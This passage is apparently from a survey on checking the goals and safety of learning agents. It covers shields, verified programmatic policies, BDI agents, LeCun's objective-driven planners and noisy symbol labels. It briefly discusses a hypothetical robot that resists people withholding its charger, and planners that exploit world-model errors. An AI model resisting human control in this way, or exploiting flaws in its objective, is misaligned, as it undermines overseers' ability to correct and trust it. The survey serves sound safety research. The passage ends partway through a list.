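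### Why the shield has to stay on

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) tested whether an agent trained behind a shield learns to be safe by itself, using a two-player version of the computer game Snake. A player wins by eating all its apples first or by cutting off the other snake. The researchers trained four neural agents, then had each play 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with one. Two of the agents also received a penalty during training for every action the shield blocked.

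| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield with penalties | 776 | 919 |
| Permissive shield with penalties | 741 | 925 |

With the shield on, all four agents did about equally well, and none lost through a collision. With it off, the agent that had trained without a shield did best. It had crashed often in training and learned to avoid crashing, while the shield had kept the other agents from crashing. Penalizing shielded agents for blocked actions only partly made up for this. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that these penalties are harder to learn from because a blocked action may come several moves before the collision it could cause. They conclude that a shield used in training must stay on afterwards. Alshiekh and colleagues reach the same conclusion about post-posed shields, because even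 an agent that receives penalties may keep unsafe actions in its final policy.

A shield can guarantee an agent's behaviour without revealing its objective. Suppose one robot has learned to deliver coffee and another has learned to seek out vases and knock them over. Behind the same shield, neither will break a vase as long as the shield's assumptions hold. Corsi and colleagues describe their robot's controller as an "unknown AI controller with unknown motives", and their proof requires no further information about it. A shield therefore provides a behaviour check for the rules it enforces, which still relies on validation and grounding, but it does not provide a goal check.

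A record of the shield's interventions is weak evidence of the agent's goal. If a robot receives the reward for the replacement action whenever the shield overrules it, a robot that only cares about coffee has no reason to stop proposing steps onto vases. A clean record isn't conclusive either, because an agent in CoinRun with a shield against enemies could run past the coin without ever triggering the shield.

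Like a proof about the finished policy, a shield can often provide safety even if nobody knows the agent's goal. A microwave oven that can't run with its door open protects people whatever the cook intends. A shield protects people in the same way in the water tank example, where the harm is easy to state, the physical limits are well understood and the agent controls only a valve. In such cases, a shield is arguably better than knowing the agent's goal, since an agent with good intentions can still make mistakes.

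The agent's goal matters again wherever a shield, or any other proof about behaviour, has gaps. A robot indifferent to vases would break one only if its route happened to take it through a gap, but a robot trying to break vases would learn to use any gap it found.

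## Can program synthesis make the policy itself checkable?

A shield leaves the neural policy as unreadable as before. The alternative is to replace the network with a program short enough for software to verify, and perhaps for a person to read. Researchers call this a programmatic policy. It may be a few lines of code or a decision tree, which picks an action by asking a series of yes-or-no questions. (Programs can also serve as world models, but the ones here choose actions.)

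Program synthesis means having software write a program. In the classical form that Manganaris and colleagues describe, the software starts from a formal specification and produces a program that is correct by construction. Most of the methods below instead start from a trained neural network, generate a program that imitates it, and then try to prove properties of that program.

Training a network first and then copying it into a program helps because programs are hard to train directly. A small change to a network's numbers usually changes its behaviour slightly, so training can improve it gradually, but changing one line of a program can change its behaviour completely. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) tried an existing algorithm that trains a decision tree without a network to copy. On cart-pole, a task in which a moving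 cart must keep a pole balanced, this tree scored about 104 out of 200 after 200,000 attempts, while a tree copied from a network scored 200.

### Copying a network into a decision tree

Their own method, VIPER, first has the neural teacher play and records each state it reaches and the action it takes. A standard algorithm fits a decision tree to these records. The tree then plays, and VIPER adds the states it reaches to the data, along with the action the teacher would have taken in each, then fits a new tree and repeats. The tree has to play because its mistakes lead to states that the teacher would never have reached, and the data must include the teacher's actions for those states too. After a set number of rounds (80 for the Atari game Pong), VIPER keeps the best tree.

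An older algorithm, DAgger, already worked this way. VIPER adds a weight for each state, equal to the state's value under the teacher minus the value of the worst action there. Suppose the office robot's position is worth 0.80. In an open corridor, the worst move wastes one step and is worth 0.72, so the weight is 0.08. Beside a vase, the worst move is worth 0 and the weight is 0.80, so VIPER samples that state ten times as often as the corridor. A small tree can't copy the teacher everywhere, and the weights make it accurate where a mistake loses the most value. VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect score at Pong, while DAgger needed 7,967. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) found that VIPER's trees don't give the best trade-off between size and performance.

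Bastani and colleagues sought a full correctness proof for a toy version of Pong in which a paddle must stop a ball from hitting the floor of a box. VIPER produced a tree of 31 nodes that played perfectly in tests. The researchers wrote the tree and the ball's motion as linear inequalities, then used a solver to search for a starting state from which the paddle misses. The solver found that the paddle can oscillate and miss when the ball starts near the edge of the screen. After the researchers either added one node to the tree or lengthened the paddle from 8 units to 9, the solver proved that the tree never loses.

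The neural teacher didn't fail in that case, so the copying had introduced the fault. But the researchers couldn't tell whether the teacher failed in other cases.

The cart-pole tree needed only three nodes, one question and two answers. The solver proved that the pole stays up, but only for the first ten steps and with simplified physics. The researchers also tried to prove that a cart-pole controller was stable, meaning it brings the system back to rest at its target. Neither the tree nor the network was stable, despite their perfect scores, because the reward only required that the pole not fall. To get a stable tree, the researchers had to train it to copy a different teacher, a classical controller designed for stability.

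### A proof by cases

A proof about a decision tree can go through its branches one at a time. For example, the hot water tank from the shielding experiments must hold between 1 and 99 litres. Each second, the level rises by 0 to 2 litres if the valve is open and falls by 0 to 1 litre if it is closed. The whole policy could be a single test that opens the valve if the level is below 50 litres and closes it otherwise.

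Suppose the level is now somewhere between 1 and 99.

- If it is below 50, the valve opens. The level can't fall, and a second later it is still below 52.
- If it is 50 or more, the valve closes. The level can't rise, and a second later it is still at least 49.

Either way, the new level is between 1 and 99, so the same argument applies to every later second and the tank never runs dry or overflows.

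But this tree breaks the tank's wear rule, which requires the valve to stay in each new position for at least three seconds. If the level is 49 litres, the valve opens, and a second later the level may be 51, so the valve closes again. A tree with three questions fixes this. It checks whether the valve is open, then closes an open valve at 60 litres or more and opens a closed one at 40 or less. The level takes at least ten seconds to reach 60 after the valve opens, and at least twenty to fall to 40 after it closes. If the valve hasn't just moved when the policy starts, the tree satisfies the wear rule, and a four-case argument shows that the level stays within bounds.

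The Pong tree has 769 nodes, 385 of them leaves. That is too many to check by hand, but a solver can do this kind of checking quickly.

### Driving a car with a few lines of code

Decision trees of this kind apply simple tests to the current state. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, searched instead for programs, written in a small language, that can also use past sensor readings. The designer supplies a sketch, a grammar that fixes the program's general shape but not its details. For a simulated racing car, the sketch allowed "if" statements that choose between PID controllers. A PID controller, a standard engineering device, corrects an error according to its current size, its recent total and how fast it is changing.

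The search begins with a pool of programs that roughly imitate a neural driver and keeps the one with the highest reward. It then tries programs with a similar structure, tuning their constants to match the network's outputs as closely as possible. The best of these drives a lap, and the situations it encounters, along with the network's response to each, are added to the data used for this matching. The process repeats until the reward stops improving. Without the sketch, or without the data from the program's own laps, twelve hours of searching found no program that could complete a lap.

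One resulting steering program fits on a line. If p is the car's distance from the centre line of the track, with opposite signs on the two sides, the steering command is

0.97 × (0 − p) + 0.05 × (the sum of the last five values of 0 − p) + 49.98 × (previous p − current p).

Verma and colleagues proved that if the recent readings of p hardly change, the steering command changes by less than 0.11 from one step to the next. They proved a similar property for acceleration. They also proved limits on the size of the commands, but called these "not very useful" here because the simulator already restricts the commands to a narrower range. These proofs don't show that the car stays on the track. Proving that would require a model of the car and the track as well as the program.

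The programs were slower than the networks, but they completed laps on four tracks they hadn't trained on, while the networks crashed on all four. This is weak evidence that programs generalize better, because the comparison used only one network for each of two training tracks.

### Keeping the network and verifying its guard

Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, build verification into the search and don't discard the network. One of their tasks is to keep an inverted pendulum upright. The designer supplies a template with two unknown numbers, and a random search adjusts them to imitate the network, with a large penalty for unsafe states. With η for the pendulum's angle and ω for how fast the angle is changing, the search produced the control action

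−12.05η − 5.87ω.

If the pendulum is leaning right and moving right, both terms push it left.

A solver then looks for a polynomial E that is positive in every unsafe state, is zero or negative in every starting state, and never increases from one step to the next while the program is in control. If it finds one, the value of E starts at or below zero and can't rise above it, so the system never becomes unsafe. If it finds none, the software halves the range of starting states and tries again. The software then finds more programs for the starting states not yet covered and joins all the programs with "if" statements. When Zhu and colleagues limited the pendulum's swing to 23 degrees, the finished program had three branches.

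They warn that a safety proof for the program doesn't carry over to the network, which may do things that the program doesn't. They therefore use the program as a shield. At each step, the shield predicts the state that the network's action would lead to, and the program takes over if that state is outside the region it can keep safe. In 1,000 simulated runs, the network controlling the pendulum failed 60 times by itself and never with the shield, which intervened in 65 of five million decisions.

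Synthesis succeeded on all 15 control tasks and took between 41 seconds and about 20 minutes. The guard increased running time by between 2% and 21%. The proofs assume that the equations describing each system are correct, apart from disturbances of limited size.

| Task | Program | Property proved | Time | Program compared with neural policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy Pong (Bastani and colleagues) | 31-node tree before repair | Never loses, after repair | Under 5 seconds | Equal score |
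| Cart-pole (Bastani and colleagues) | 3-node tree | Pole stays up for ten steps | 1.5 seconds | Equal score |
| Atari Pong (Bastani and colleagues) | 769-node tree | How far a state can change before the action does | Under 3 seconds per state | Equal score |
| Racing car (Verma and colleagues) | A few lines | Steady readings give steady commands | Not given | Laps 13% and 45% slower on two tracks |
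| Pendulum (Zhu and colleagues) | 3 branches | Never swings past 23 degrees | 18 minutes, including the search | 33% longer to settle |
| Self-driving car (Zhu and colleagues) | 1 branch | Never leaves the road | 3 minutes, including the search | 3.5 times as long to settle |

In the last two rows, the neural policy is the network with its guard. On Atari Pong, Bastani and colleagues also ran a leading network verification tool on a neural policy for the same five states. The tool took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes on four of them and timed out after an hour on the fifth.

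The programs are small partly because they handle small tasks. For a simulated running robot, VIPER's tree had 9,757 nodes and earned 4% less reward than the network, and the researchers report no proof about that tree. Every program in the table receives a few measured quantities, such as positions and speeds, as input. If those quantities have to come from a camera, the system still needs a neural network and a grounding check.

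### Reading a program out of a network

VIPER copies what a network does without looking inside it. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) instead tried to use a network's internal workings to recover the algorithm it had learned. Their networks read a list one item at a time and carry a memory from each item to the next.

The MIPS method searches for the smallest network that does a task perfectly, then simplifies that network's weights and examines its memory states. In a network trained to add binary numbers, 10,000 recorded states fell into four tight clusters, which two bits can represent, an output bit and a carry bit. MIPS translates the states into bits or whole numbers, looks for short formulas that describe how they change, and writes the result as Python code.

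MIPS succeeded on 32 of 62 tasks, such as finding the sum of the last five numbers. The researchers had already dropped every task their networks couldn't learn perfectly, so the 52% success rate applies only to tasks that a small network could. Some failures came from noise in the memory states, and others from networks that stored information as continuous quantities, which MIPS couldn't convert into bits or whole numbers.

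Michaud and colleagues translated one of the programs, the binary adder, by hand into Dafny, a language with a built-in prover, and proved that it correctly adds every pair of ten-bit numbers. There are only about a million such pairs, so a computer could also have tested them all, but the same approach could cover programs with too many inputs to test.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), an international research agenda, lists turning part of what a machine has learned into formally verified code among its routes to guaranteed safety. To illustrate why only part can be converted, it describes a physicist who could program a rocket-steering algorithm she had discovered, but not the image processing by which she recognizes her mother. By this analogy, the office robot's route planning could be converted, but its ability to recognize a glass vase could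 not. The agenda suggests that losing such abilities could be a benefit, since a system limited to what it can write as verified code has fewer capabilities to misuse. It also acknowledges that current methods can't give strong assurances about how frontier systems behave.

Proofs now take much less time and labor to produce. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one person using consumer AI products built a machine-verified system, from application software down to a chip design, in five weeks. Comparable projects used to take teams of experts years. But a proof shows only that code has the stated property, which may not be the right one. *Correctness Firewalls for Synthesized Database Components* (2026) cites a study in which AI agents had to prove their own code correct, and more than half of the "verified" code was wrong. *MAGS* (2026), a system in which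 AI agents translate programs into Dafny and verify them, sets the safety definitions in advance so that the agents writing the proofs can't weaken them. Before using the definitions, its developers check that they accept every program in a set of safe examples and reject every program in a set of unsafe ones. They also audit a random fifth of the definitions by hand.

### Readable programs without proofs

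Some researchers use "verify" to mean that a person can read the program and follow it. In *Scheduling That Speaks*, Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026) describe their factory-scheduling programs as easier for people to "understand, verify, and edit". Each job needs several machines in a fixed order, and the goal is to finish the last job as early as possible. Their method searches for programs without a neural teacher. They report that the programs produce better schedules than neural methods and traditional rules of thumb, so a readable policy needn't perform worse than a network.

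One of their programs chooses among three standard rules of thumb by calculating weighted sums of five measures, such as the share of machines that are free. If all five measures are 0.5, the first sum is 0.235, which is positive, so the factory gives priority to the job with the most work remaining. If the measure that compares the jobs' shortest remaining operations rises to 0.7, the first sum falls to −0.13. The second sum is then 0.31, and the factory gives priority to the job with the fewest operations remaining. The arithmetic is easy to follow, but it doesn't show why such a small change should nearly reverse the priorities.

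Hu and colleagues also present a theorem that the gap between the best program their language can express and the best possible policy shrinks exponentially as programs get deeper. This result is about the language, so it doesn't establish, for example, that the program above always finishes within 10% of the shortest possible time. By contrast, software has proved things about the Pong tree, but few people would learn much from reading its 769 nodes.

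### Does a verified program have a known objective?

Proving a property of a program establishes a limit on what the program does, but not why it does it. The designer of the water tank's tree might have trained it to save heating energy, or to keep half a tank in reserve in case the supply fails. The tree and the proof could be identical in both cases, so the training objective can't be recovered from the tree, even though the tree is completely transparent.

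The missing reason matters less for a program this small than it would for a network. The tree specifies an action for every water level and valve position, so anyone can work out what it would do in a changed environment. If a new pump doubles the inflow to at most 4 litres per second, a level that starts below 50 ends below 54 instead of 52, and the one-question tree still can't overflow. Repeating the behaviour check with a model of the new environment therefore largely settles the goal check too.

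A short program can also reveal goal misgeneralization. If someone wrote the CoinRun agent as a few lines of code, the code might refer to enemies, obstacles and moving right but not the coin. A policy that doesn't use the coin's position, or anything that depends on it, can't be seeking the coin. Verma and colleagues' acceleration program uses only two of the car's 29 sensors, so a reader can rule out any direct influence from the other 27. But finding the coin's position in a program wouldn't prove that the agent seeks the coin, because the program could use the position to avoid it.

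Sometimes a program's objective is clear from its code. The steering program above compares the car's position with 0, the centre of the track, and corrects the difference, much as a thermostat set to 20 degrees corrects the temperature. The acceleration program's target is an engine-speed reading of 0.44 when the car is almost exactly on the centre line, and 0.40 otherwise. But the reward depended on the car's speed, angle and position on the track, so anyone comparing the program with the reward can see that the engine-speed target is a substitute for what the designers rewarded.

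A program's objective can be unclear even when the program is short. Verma and colleagues also generated a program for Acrobot, a two-link arm that must swing its tip above a certain height. The entire program chooses one action if a particular sensor reading is below −0.1357 and another otherwise. It contains no height, and a reader who didn't already know the task would have little chance of guessing it.

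Unhelpful variables can hide an aim just as well. One of the programs that MIPS extracted starts with a = 72 and b = 513, then repeatedly applies these rules to each input x:

new a = a − x + 1, and new b = b − a + x + 71.

The code outputs b − 513, which is the position of a falling object. If v stands for 72 − a, the first rule becomes "new v = v + x − 1", which is a velocity changed by a push x and by gravity. The second rule adds the new velocity to the position. The code is exact and complete, but its purpose becomes clear only after someone finds the right names for its variables.

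These advantages apply when the program is in control. The pendulum program of Zhu and colleagues always pushes the pendulum towards upright, so its aim is obvious, but it made only 65 of five million decisions. The network made the rest, and reading the program doesn't reveal the network's objective.

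## Is it different when the agent consults its written objective as it acts?

The rule that rewarded the CoinRun agent for coins shaped its network during training and was not used afterward. In other designs, the agent reads the written objective whenever it chooses an action. An agent that looked up the goal "coin" would still head for the coin after someone moved it, if it could tell where the coin was.

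### Agents with explicit beliefs and goals

Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents are the best case for checking an agent's objective, because their goals are entries in a list that the program consults. A belief is a statement the agent stores as true, a desire is a long-term goal, and an intention is a goal the agent is pursuing. A programmer writes the agent's plans. In Gwendolen, a language for such agents, each plan has a trigger (usually a new goal or belief), a guard (conditions that must hold before the plan can run) and a body (the steps to carry out, including motor commands).

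Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, describe a robot that searches a collapsed building, represented as a three-by-three grid, for a buried person. The robot's goal is to reach a point where it can leave. The researchers verified the robot with AJPF, a model checker that runs the agent's actual program on a modified Java virtual machine and explores every possible run. Whenever the robot consults its sensors, AJPF tries both "person here" and "nobody here". The researchers proved that the robot never believes it can leave unless it believes either that it has found the person or that the area is empty. They also proved that if the robot never believes it sees anyone, it will eventually believe it has visited all nine squares.

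These properties can refer to beliefs, goals, intentions and actions, so Dennis and colleagues can verify why an agent chose something as well as what it chose. They replace the usual safety property, "always not bad", with "the agent always believes not bad", to show that the agent never deliberately makes a choice it believes to be unsafe. For a second robot, which lifts rubble, they proved that if it believes a person is trapped at some square, it will eventually either intend to free the person or believe the person is free. "Intend" means that the goal is in the agent's list and the agent has selected a plan for it. The goal can therefore be read from the list, whereas Langosco and colleagues inferred the CoinRun agent's goal from its behaviour when they gave it a wall it could run through.

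But a proof about an agent's beliefs doesn't show that those beliefs are true. In the published code, the search robot adds "at this square" to its beliefs as it orders its motors to go there, without checking that it arrives. If its wheels jam, both proofs still hold, but the robot will come to believe that it has searched all nine squares and will give up without having moved.

Dennis and colleagues state the missing links as assumptions. They assume that the robot believes it is in a square exactly when it is there, and believes it sees a person exactly when they share a square. If the person also stays still, the robot is certain to find them. If the person can move, the proof fails because the two might keep missing each other. The assumptions about belief are the grounding check written as formulas, and somebody still has to test whether they hold for the real sensors and wheels.

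The method also worked on software that its programmers had not written with verification in mind, a controller for satellites that fly in formation and can switch fuel lines if a thruster breaks. With no breakages, AJPF took 10 seconds and 33 states to prove that a satellite will eventually believe it is holding its position, assuming that its requests for a route succeed and that following the route works. When any of the three thrusters could break, a weaker result (the satellite eventually believes either that it is in position or that it has a broken thruster) took 79 minutes and 16,609 states. The analysis found mistakes that simulation and testing had missed, such as a missing plan for when the satellite learns of a broken thruster after it has already aborted. Dennis and colleagues also checked a satellite's reasons for acting, proving that it reports being in position only if it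 believes that it is in position and that this position is the one it was assigned.

Their third case is a car with adaptive cruise control, which must keep a safe distance and change lanes only when that is safe. Other researchers had already analysed the physics, from two cars in one lane up to any number of cars and lanes. Their proofs about how the cars move complement the proofs about what the agent decides. *A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle* (2017) applies Gwendolen and AJPF to another self-driving vehicle, and *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) recommends giving all of an autonomous system's executive decisions to symbolic components of this sort.

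Dennis and Fisher, with Marija Slavkovik and Matt Webster, extended the method to ethical choices in 2016. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes their agent, ETHAN. In an emergency, a separate planner sends ETHAN several plans, each labelled with the ethical principles it would violate. ETHAN ranks them by a written policy and picks the best. Model checking proved that if ETHAN picks a plan that violates a principle, every other available plan is worse.

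"Worse" here means worse according to the policy and the labels. Suppose the office robot can reach a fire extinguisher either by knocking over a vase or by pushing past a visitor, and the policy treats hurting people as worse than damaging property. ETHAN would choose to break the vase. If the planner overlooked the visitor, the second plan's label would list no violations, so ETHAN would choose that plan, and ETHAN's proof would still hold. The policy needs validation and the labels need a grounding check, but there is little doubt about ETHAN's objective.

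### Planning against a fixed cost

Programmers can write a plan for every fuel-line failure on a satellite, but they can hardly write one for everything that might happen while a robot clears a dinner table. A planner that searches for its own actions needs only an objective and a world model. It predicts where each candidate sequence of actions would lead, scores the predicted outcomes against the written objective, and carries out the sequence with the best score.

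Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer and Meta's former chief AI scientist, calls this "objective-driven AI". His new company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion (Brown University, 2026). *World Models* (LeCun, 2026) presents a design in which a perception network turns sensor data into a representation of the current state, and a learned world model predicts the states that would follow from each sequence of actions. The planner looks for the sequence with the lowest total cost. This total combines a task cost, which depends on the final state, with guardrail costs, which penalize unsafe states along the way.

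LeCun's original 2022 proposal has an "intrinsic cost" module that engineers hard-wire and that learning can never alter. A second module, the critic, is a trained network that estimates future intrinsic cost. LeCun concludes that such systems would be controllable and safe, and LeCun (2024) adds that, unlike language models, they would be so "By design, not by fine-tuning". Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that he believes they would be safe by construction, with a risk comparable to that of air travel.

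Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied to the 2022 proposal in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He accepts that the design might lead to controllable AI, but only if someone works out what to put in the cost module. LeCun's paper suggests drives such as hunger, curiosity and pleasure at other people's joy. Byrnes points out that a robot with a cost for low battery has a reason to stop people from withholding its charger. Nobody can write a formula for joy, so he imagines the obvious substitute, a network trained to predict people's scores for how happy the humans in video frames look. Engineers would then freeze the network and install it as part of the cost.

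The "fixed" cost is then itself a learned network, and Byrnes expects two failures. Freezing the network stops the cost from drifting, but the network may still give top ratings to situations unlike any it was trained on, such as people strapped to beds on heroin drips who keep thanking the robot. The critic may likewise misjudge new kinds of plans. The planner makes both problems worse because it searches for whatever scores best, so it is likely to find any plan that the networks wrongly rate as excellent.

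No one has fully answered Byrnes's points. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* suggests changes to the architecture that might address them. LeCun restated his position in 2025, and The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* lists his examples of guardrails. These range from empathy and subservience to humans to narrow rules such as not swinging an arm near people, especially while holding a kitchen knife. The narrow rules partly answer Byrnes because they need a detector for people and knives but no theory of human welfare. They seem adequate for a kitchen robot, but much less so for a system that invents new technology, which is the case Byrnes has in mind.

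The systems built so far don't settle the dispute. DINO-WM, V-JEPA 2 and LeWorldModel, all of which appear in LeCun's 2026 slides, plan towards an image of the desired outcome, and their cost function mainly measures the distance between the predicted final state and that image. A task like pushing a block to a marked spot therefore doesn't require anyone to define a concept like joy. But these systems do show what happens when a planner has a reasonable cost function and an imperfect world model.

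### The right cost and the wrong plan

Suppose the office robot is at the end of a corridor, with the office door 6 metres ahead and a vase 9 metres ahead. The cost is the robot's final distance from the door in metres, plus 100 if it hits the vase. The staff agree that this is what they want. Each unit of motor effort really moves the robot 2 metres, but the world model has learned that it moves 1 metre. The planner compares two plans:

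| Plan | Predicted stop | Predicted cost | Actual stop | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 units of effort | 3 metres | 3 | 6 metres | 0 |
| 6 units of effort | 6 metres | 0 | 12 metres, through the vase | 106 |

The planner picks the second plan, since 0 is less than 3. This minimizes the predicted cost, but the robot still breaks the vase. The guardrail doesn't help because it applies to the predicted route, which ends 3 metres short of the vase.

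Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, traced real failures to an error of this size. One of DINO-WM's tasks requires an agent to pass through a door in a wall. In the training data for this task, each unit of action moved the agent two units in the images but only one in the recorded positions. The model therefore underestimated by half how far each action moved the agent, and the planner exploited this by choosing actions that were too large. The model's error on ordinary test data looked normal.

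The planner in that experiment sampled 300 action sequences per round, kept the 30 with the lowest predicted cost and sampled the next 300 around those. Its success rate rose to 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. By round 30, the planner was failing on 52% of the problems it had solved earlier. The predicted cost was almost useless for telling failed plans from successful ones.

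*CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) explains why longer searches can produce worse plans. A plan's predicted cost equals its true cost minus the amount by which the model underestimates it. A search can therefore lower the predicted cost by finding a better plan or by finding one whose cost the model underestimates more. In the paper's maze experiments, the first 10 steps of search reduced the true error from 25.3 to 23.0. After 90 steps it had risen to 23.4, although the predicted error had continued to fall.

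The same world model was better at comparing plans that had not already been optimized against it. It picked the best of eight plans 27% of the time for recorded action sequences and 22% for sequences proposed by a separate trained network. For plans that a long search had optimized against the model, it was right 12% of the time, which is no better than chance. Liu and colleagues therefore have the separate network propose plans and use the world model mainly to choose among them. Their planner succeeds more often with less computing, but a trained network now determines which plans are considered.

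Tian and colleagues tested thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner. Seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8%. The researchers reduced the problem by adding a small network that estimates from the predicted states how much total action would have produced each change, then penalizing plans whose actions don't match. This raised success on the wall task from 39% to 76%, close to the 82% they got by correcting the faulty data. Replanning also helps. The original planner succeeded 88% of the time when each search was limited to 10 rounds and it made a second plan after the first. But replanning can't undo some mistakes, such as breaking a vase.

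*Stuck in Place* (2026) mentions other countermeasures, including short predictions and models that estimate their own uncertainty. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun says that future systems should be able to predict how reliable their predictions are. Such an estimate would help if it stayed accurate during the planner's search, but it would be another learned quantity that the planner could exploit.

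### How much easier is the goal check?

Checking the goals of a BDI agent with hand-written plans mostly means reading them and model-checking the program, and most of the remaining doubt is about grounding. With a planner, a tester can change the written cost function and see whether the behaviour changes to match, without retraining anything. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* argues that such agents would be much easier to interpret because they plan explicitly with a model that only makes predictions, provided people can understand the model's internal states. Engineers can also compare each prediction with what then happens, which they can't do for a policy network that outputs only actions.

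The learned parts bring back much of the difficulty, and the critic is the clearest case. Suppose a planner looked ten steps ahead and used the CoinRun agent's critic to estimate the value of everything after that. This critic valued the end wall and ignored the coin, so the planner would head for the wall whenever the coin was more than ten steps away, even if its written cost depended only on coins. This would be goal misgeneralization despite a readable objective.

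When an agent's goal is an image, how the agent perceives that image can change the goal itself. *Spoofing the Latent State* (2026) reports that small changes to the goal image cut LeWorldModel's success at a block-pushing task from 87% to 32%. The attack did not alter the world model or the search procedure, and a person checking the image would not have noticed the changes.

An agent with the right goal but a wrong world model can behave like an agent with the wrong goal. Someone watching a robot hit a vase couldn't tell whether its goal was to hit the vase or it had misjudged its own motors. The damage is the same either way, but the repair differs, since better data would correct the misjudgement and not the goal.

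A planner can avoid all of these problems if it has no critic, its world model is exact and its labels come from a list of coordinates. The coffee robot on its small grid could work this way.

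## What happens when a neural network decides which symbols are true?

A list of coordinates records where the decorations stand, but not whether one has broken, so suppose a camera is used to detect that. After every move, a neural classifier uses the camera image to report whether the robot has just broken a decoration, and two more classifiers report "coffee" and "office". The reward machine, the shield and any proof about the policy all rely on these reports, so every guarantee so far holds only if the reports are right. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (2022) notes that this problem affects any reinforcement learning method that uses a labelling function, not just reward machines.

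### Following one wrong label

Suppose the robot has its coffee, so the reward machine is in u₁. On its seventh move, the robot knocks over a glass vase, and the classifier misses the breakage. Because the classifier reports no proposition as true, the machine stays in u₁, and the robot earns a reward of 1 when it reaches the office on its tenth move. The earlier proof that no robot can earn reward after breaking a decoration is still valid, but it covers only the breakages the classifier reports.

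A false alarm has the opposite effect. If the classifier mistakes spilled paper clips for broken china, the episode ends and a careful robot earns no reward. A single false report of "coffee" moves the machine from u₀ to u₁. The table has no transition back, so the machine's state is wrong for the rest of the run and the robot can earn a reward of 1 by delivering an empty cup. Some errors are harmless, such as a false "coffee" when the machine is already in u₁.

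Small error rates add up over a long run. If the classifier's reports are wrong on 0.1% of steps and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in 1,000 steps is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Reducing that chance to 1% would require a classifier that errs on about one step in 100,000.

Real errors are rarely independent. A classifier that misses a glass vase in one image will probably miss it in the next. An average error rate of 0.1% could also come from one day in a thousand when low sun shines into the camera and every report is wrong. Most runs would then be flawless, but taking more pictures on the bad day wouldn't help.

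### Tracking a probability instead of a guess

One remedy is to estimate how likely each machine state is, given everything the robot has seen. In *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared three ways to do this. In their simplest task, a robot must dig up gold and take it to a depot, but it can't reliably tell gold from iron pyrite.

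The naive method treats the classifier's best guess as true. One nearby cell contained pyrite, but the robot estimated a 60% chance that it was gold, so it typically dug there once and went straight to the depot. In another task, a simulated car with only a forward-facing camera learned to reverse through an intersection, even at a red light. It couldn't see the light while reversing, and since the light was red less than half the time, its best guess was always that it hadn't run a red light.

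The second method keeps a probability for each machine state but treats every report as independent. If the robot digs in a cell with a 30% chance of gold, its belief that it has gold is 30% after one dig, 51% after two and 1 − 0.7ᵏ after k, which reaches 97% after ten. The real chance is still 30%, because digging again doesn't change whether the cell contains gold. Robots using this method dug repeatedly in the same place. A cleaning robot with the same fault wandered outside the kitchen without going in. Each chore had a one-in-three chance of being done already, and the robot in effect counted that chance again at every step until it was almost certain that the kitchen was clean.

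For the third method, Li and colleagues trained a network to estimate the reward machine's state directly from the whole history, so it could learn which reports were linked. On all four tasks, agents using this method did about as well as agents with perfect labels. Agents with a memory but no access to the machine made little progress, so the symbolic structure is still useful when the labels are noisy.

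The guarantee is much weaker than the one for perfect labels. Li and colleagues prove that an ideal estimator of the third kind would give exactly the right probabilities, and that the other two methods can't always do so when some facts are hidden from the robot. They prove nothing about how close a trained estimator comes. Theirs needed 2,000 labelled episodes for each of the three larger tasks, and they warn that it could learn rare transitions badly. In a well-run office, breaking a vase is a rare transition. (*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* also tracks beliefs over machine states, while inferring the machine itself from noisy labels.)

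### Right answers from the wrong symbols

Labelled images are expensive, so many neurosymbolic systems train the classifier using only the rules and the correct final answers. The network has to learn the symbols in between, and it may learn symbols that give the right answers but have the wrong meanings. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut.

Marra, Genevès and colleagues give two examples in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026). In the first, a driving system must stop for red lights and for pedestrians. It may learn to represent pedestrians as red lights, since both mean "stop", and every decision will be correct. If engineers then reuse the classifier in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will drive at pedestrians. In the second, a network receives three images of handwritten digits and learns only that the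 first two digits must add up to the third. It can satisfy this rule by reading every digit as 0, since 0 + 0 = 0.

The driving example comes from Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, who worked out how to count such shortcuts. Let g be the true concepts in a scene, such as "red light, no pedestrian". Let α be the mapping from the true concepts to the ones the network reports, and let β be the rule that turns concepts into a decision. Assuming that each image determines its concepts and the concepts determine the decision, a mapping fits the training data perfectly if

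β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data.

The intended mapping, which leaves every concept unchanged, always passes. Any other mapping that passes is a shortcut, and more data of the same kind can't remove it.

If the only concepts are "red" and "pedestrian", a scene with neither must map to "neither", because only that combination lets the car go. Each of the other three combinations can map to any of the three that stop the car. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 perfect mappings, 26 of them shortcuts, even if the training data includes all four combinations.

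Marconato and colleagues identify several ways to reduce the count:

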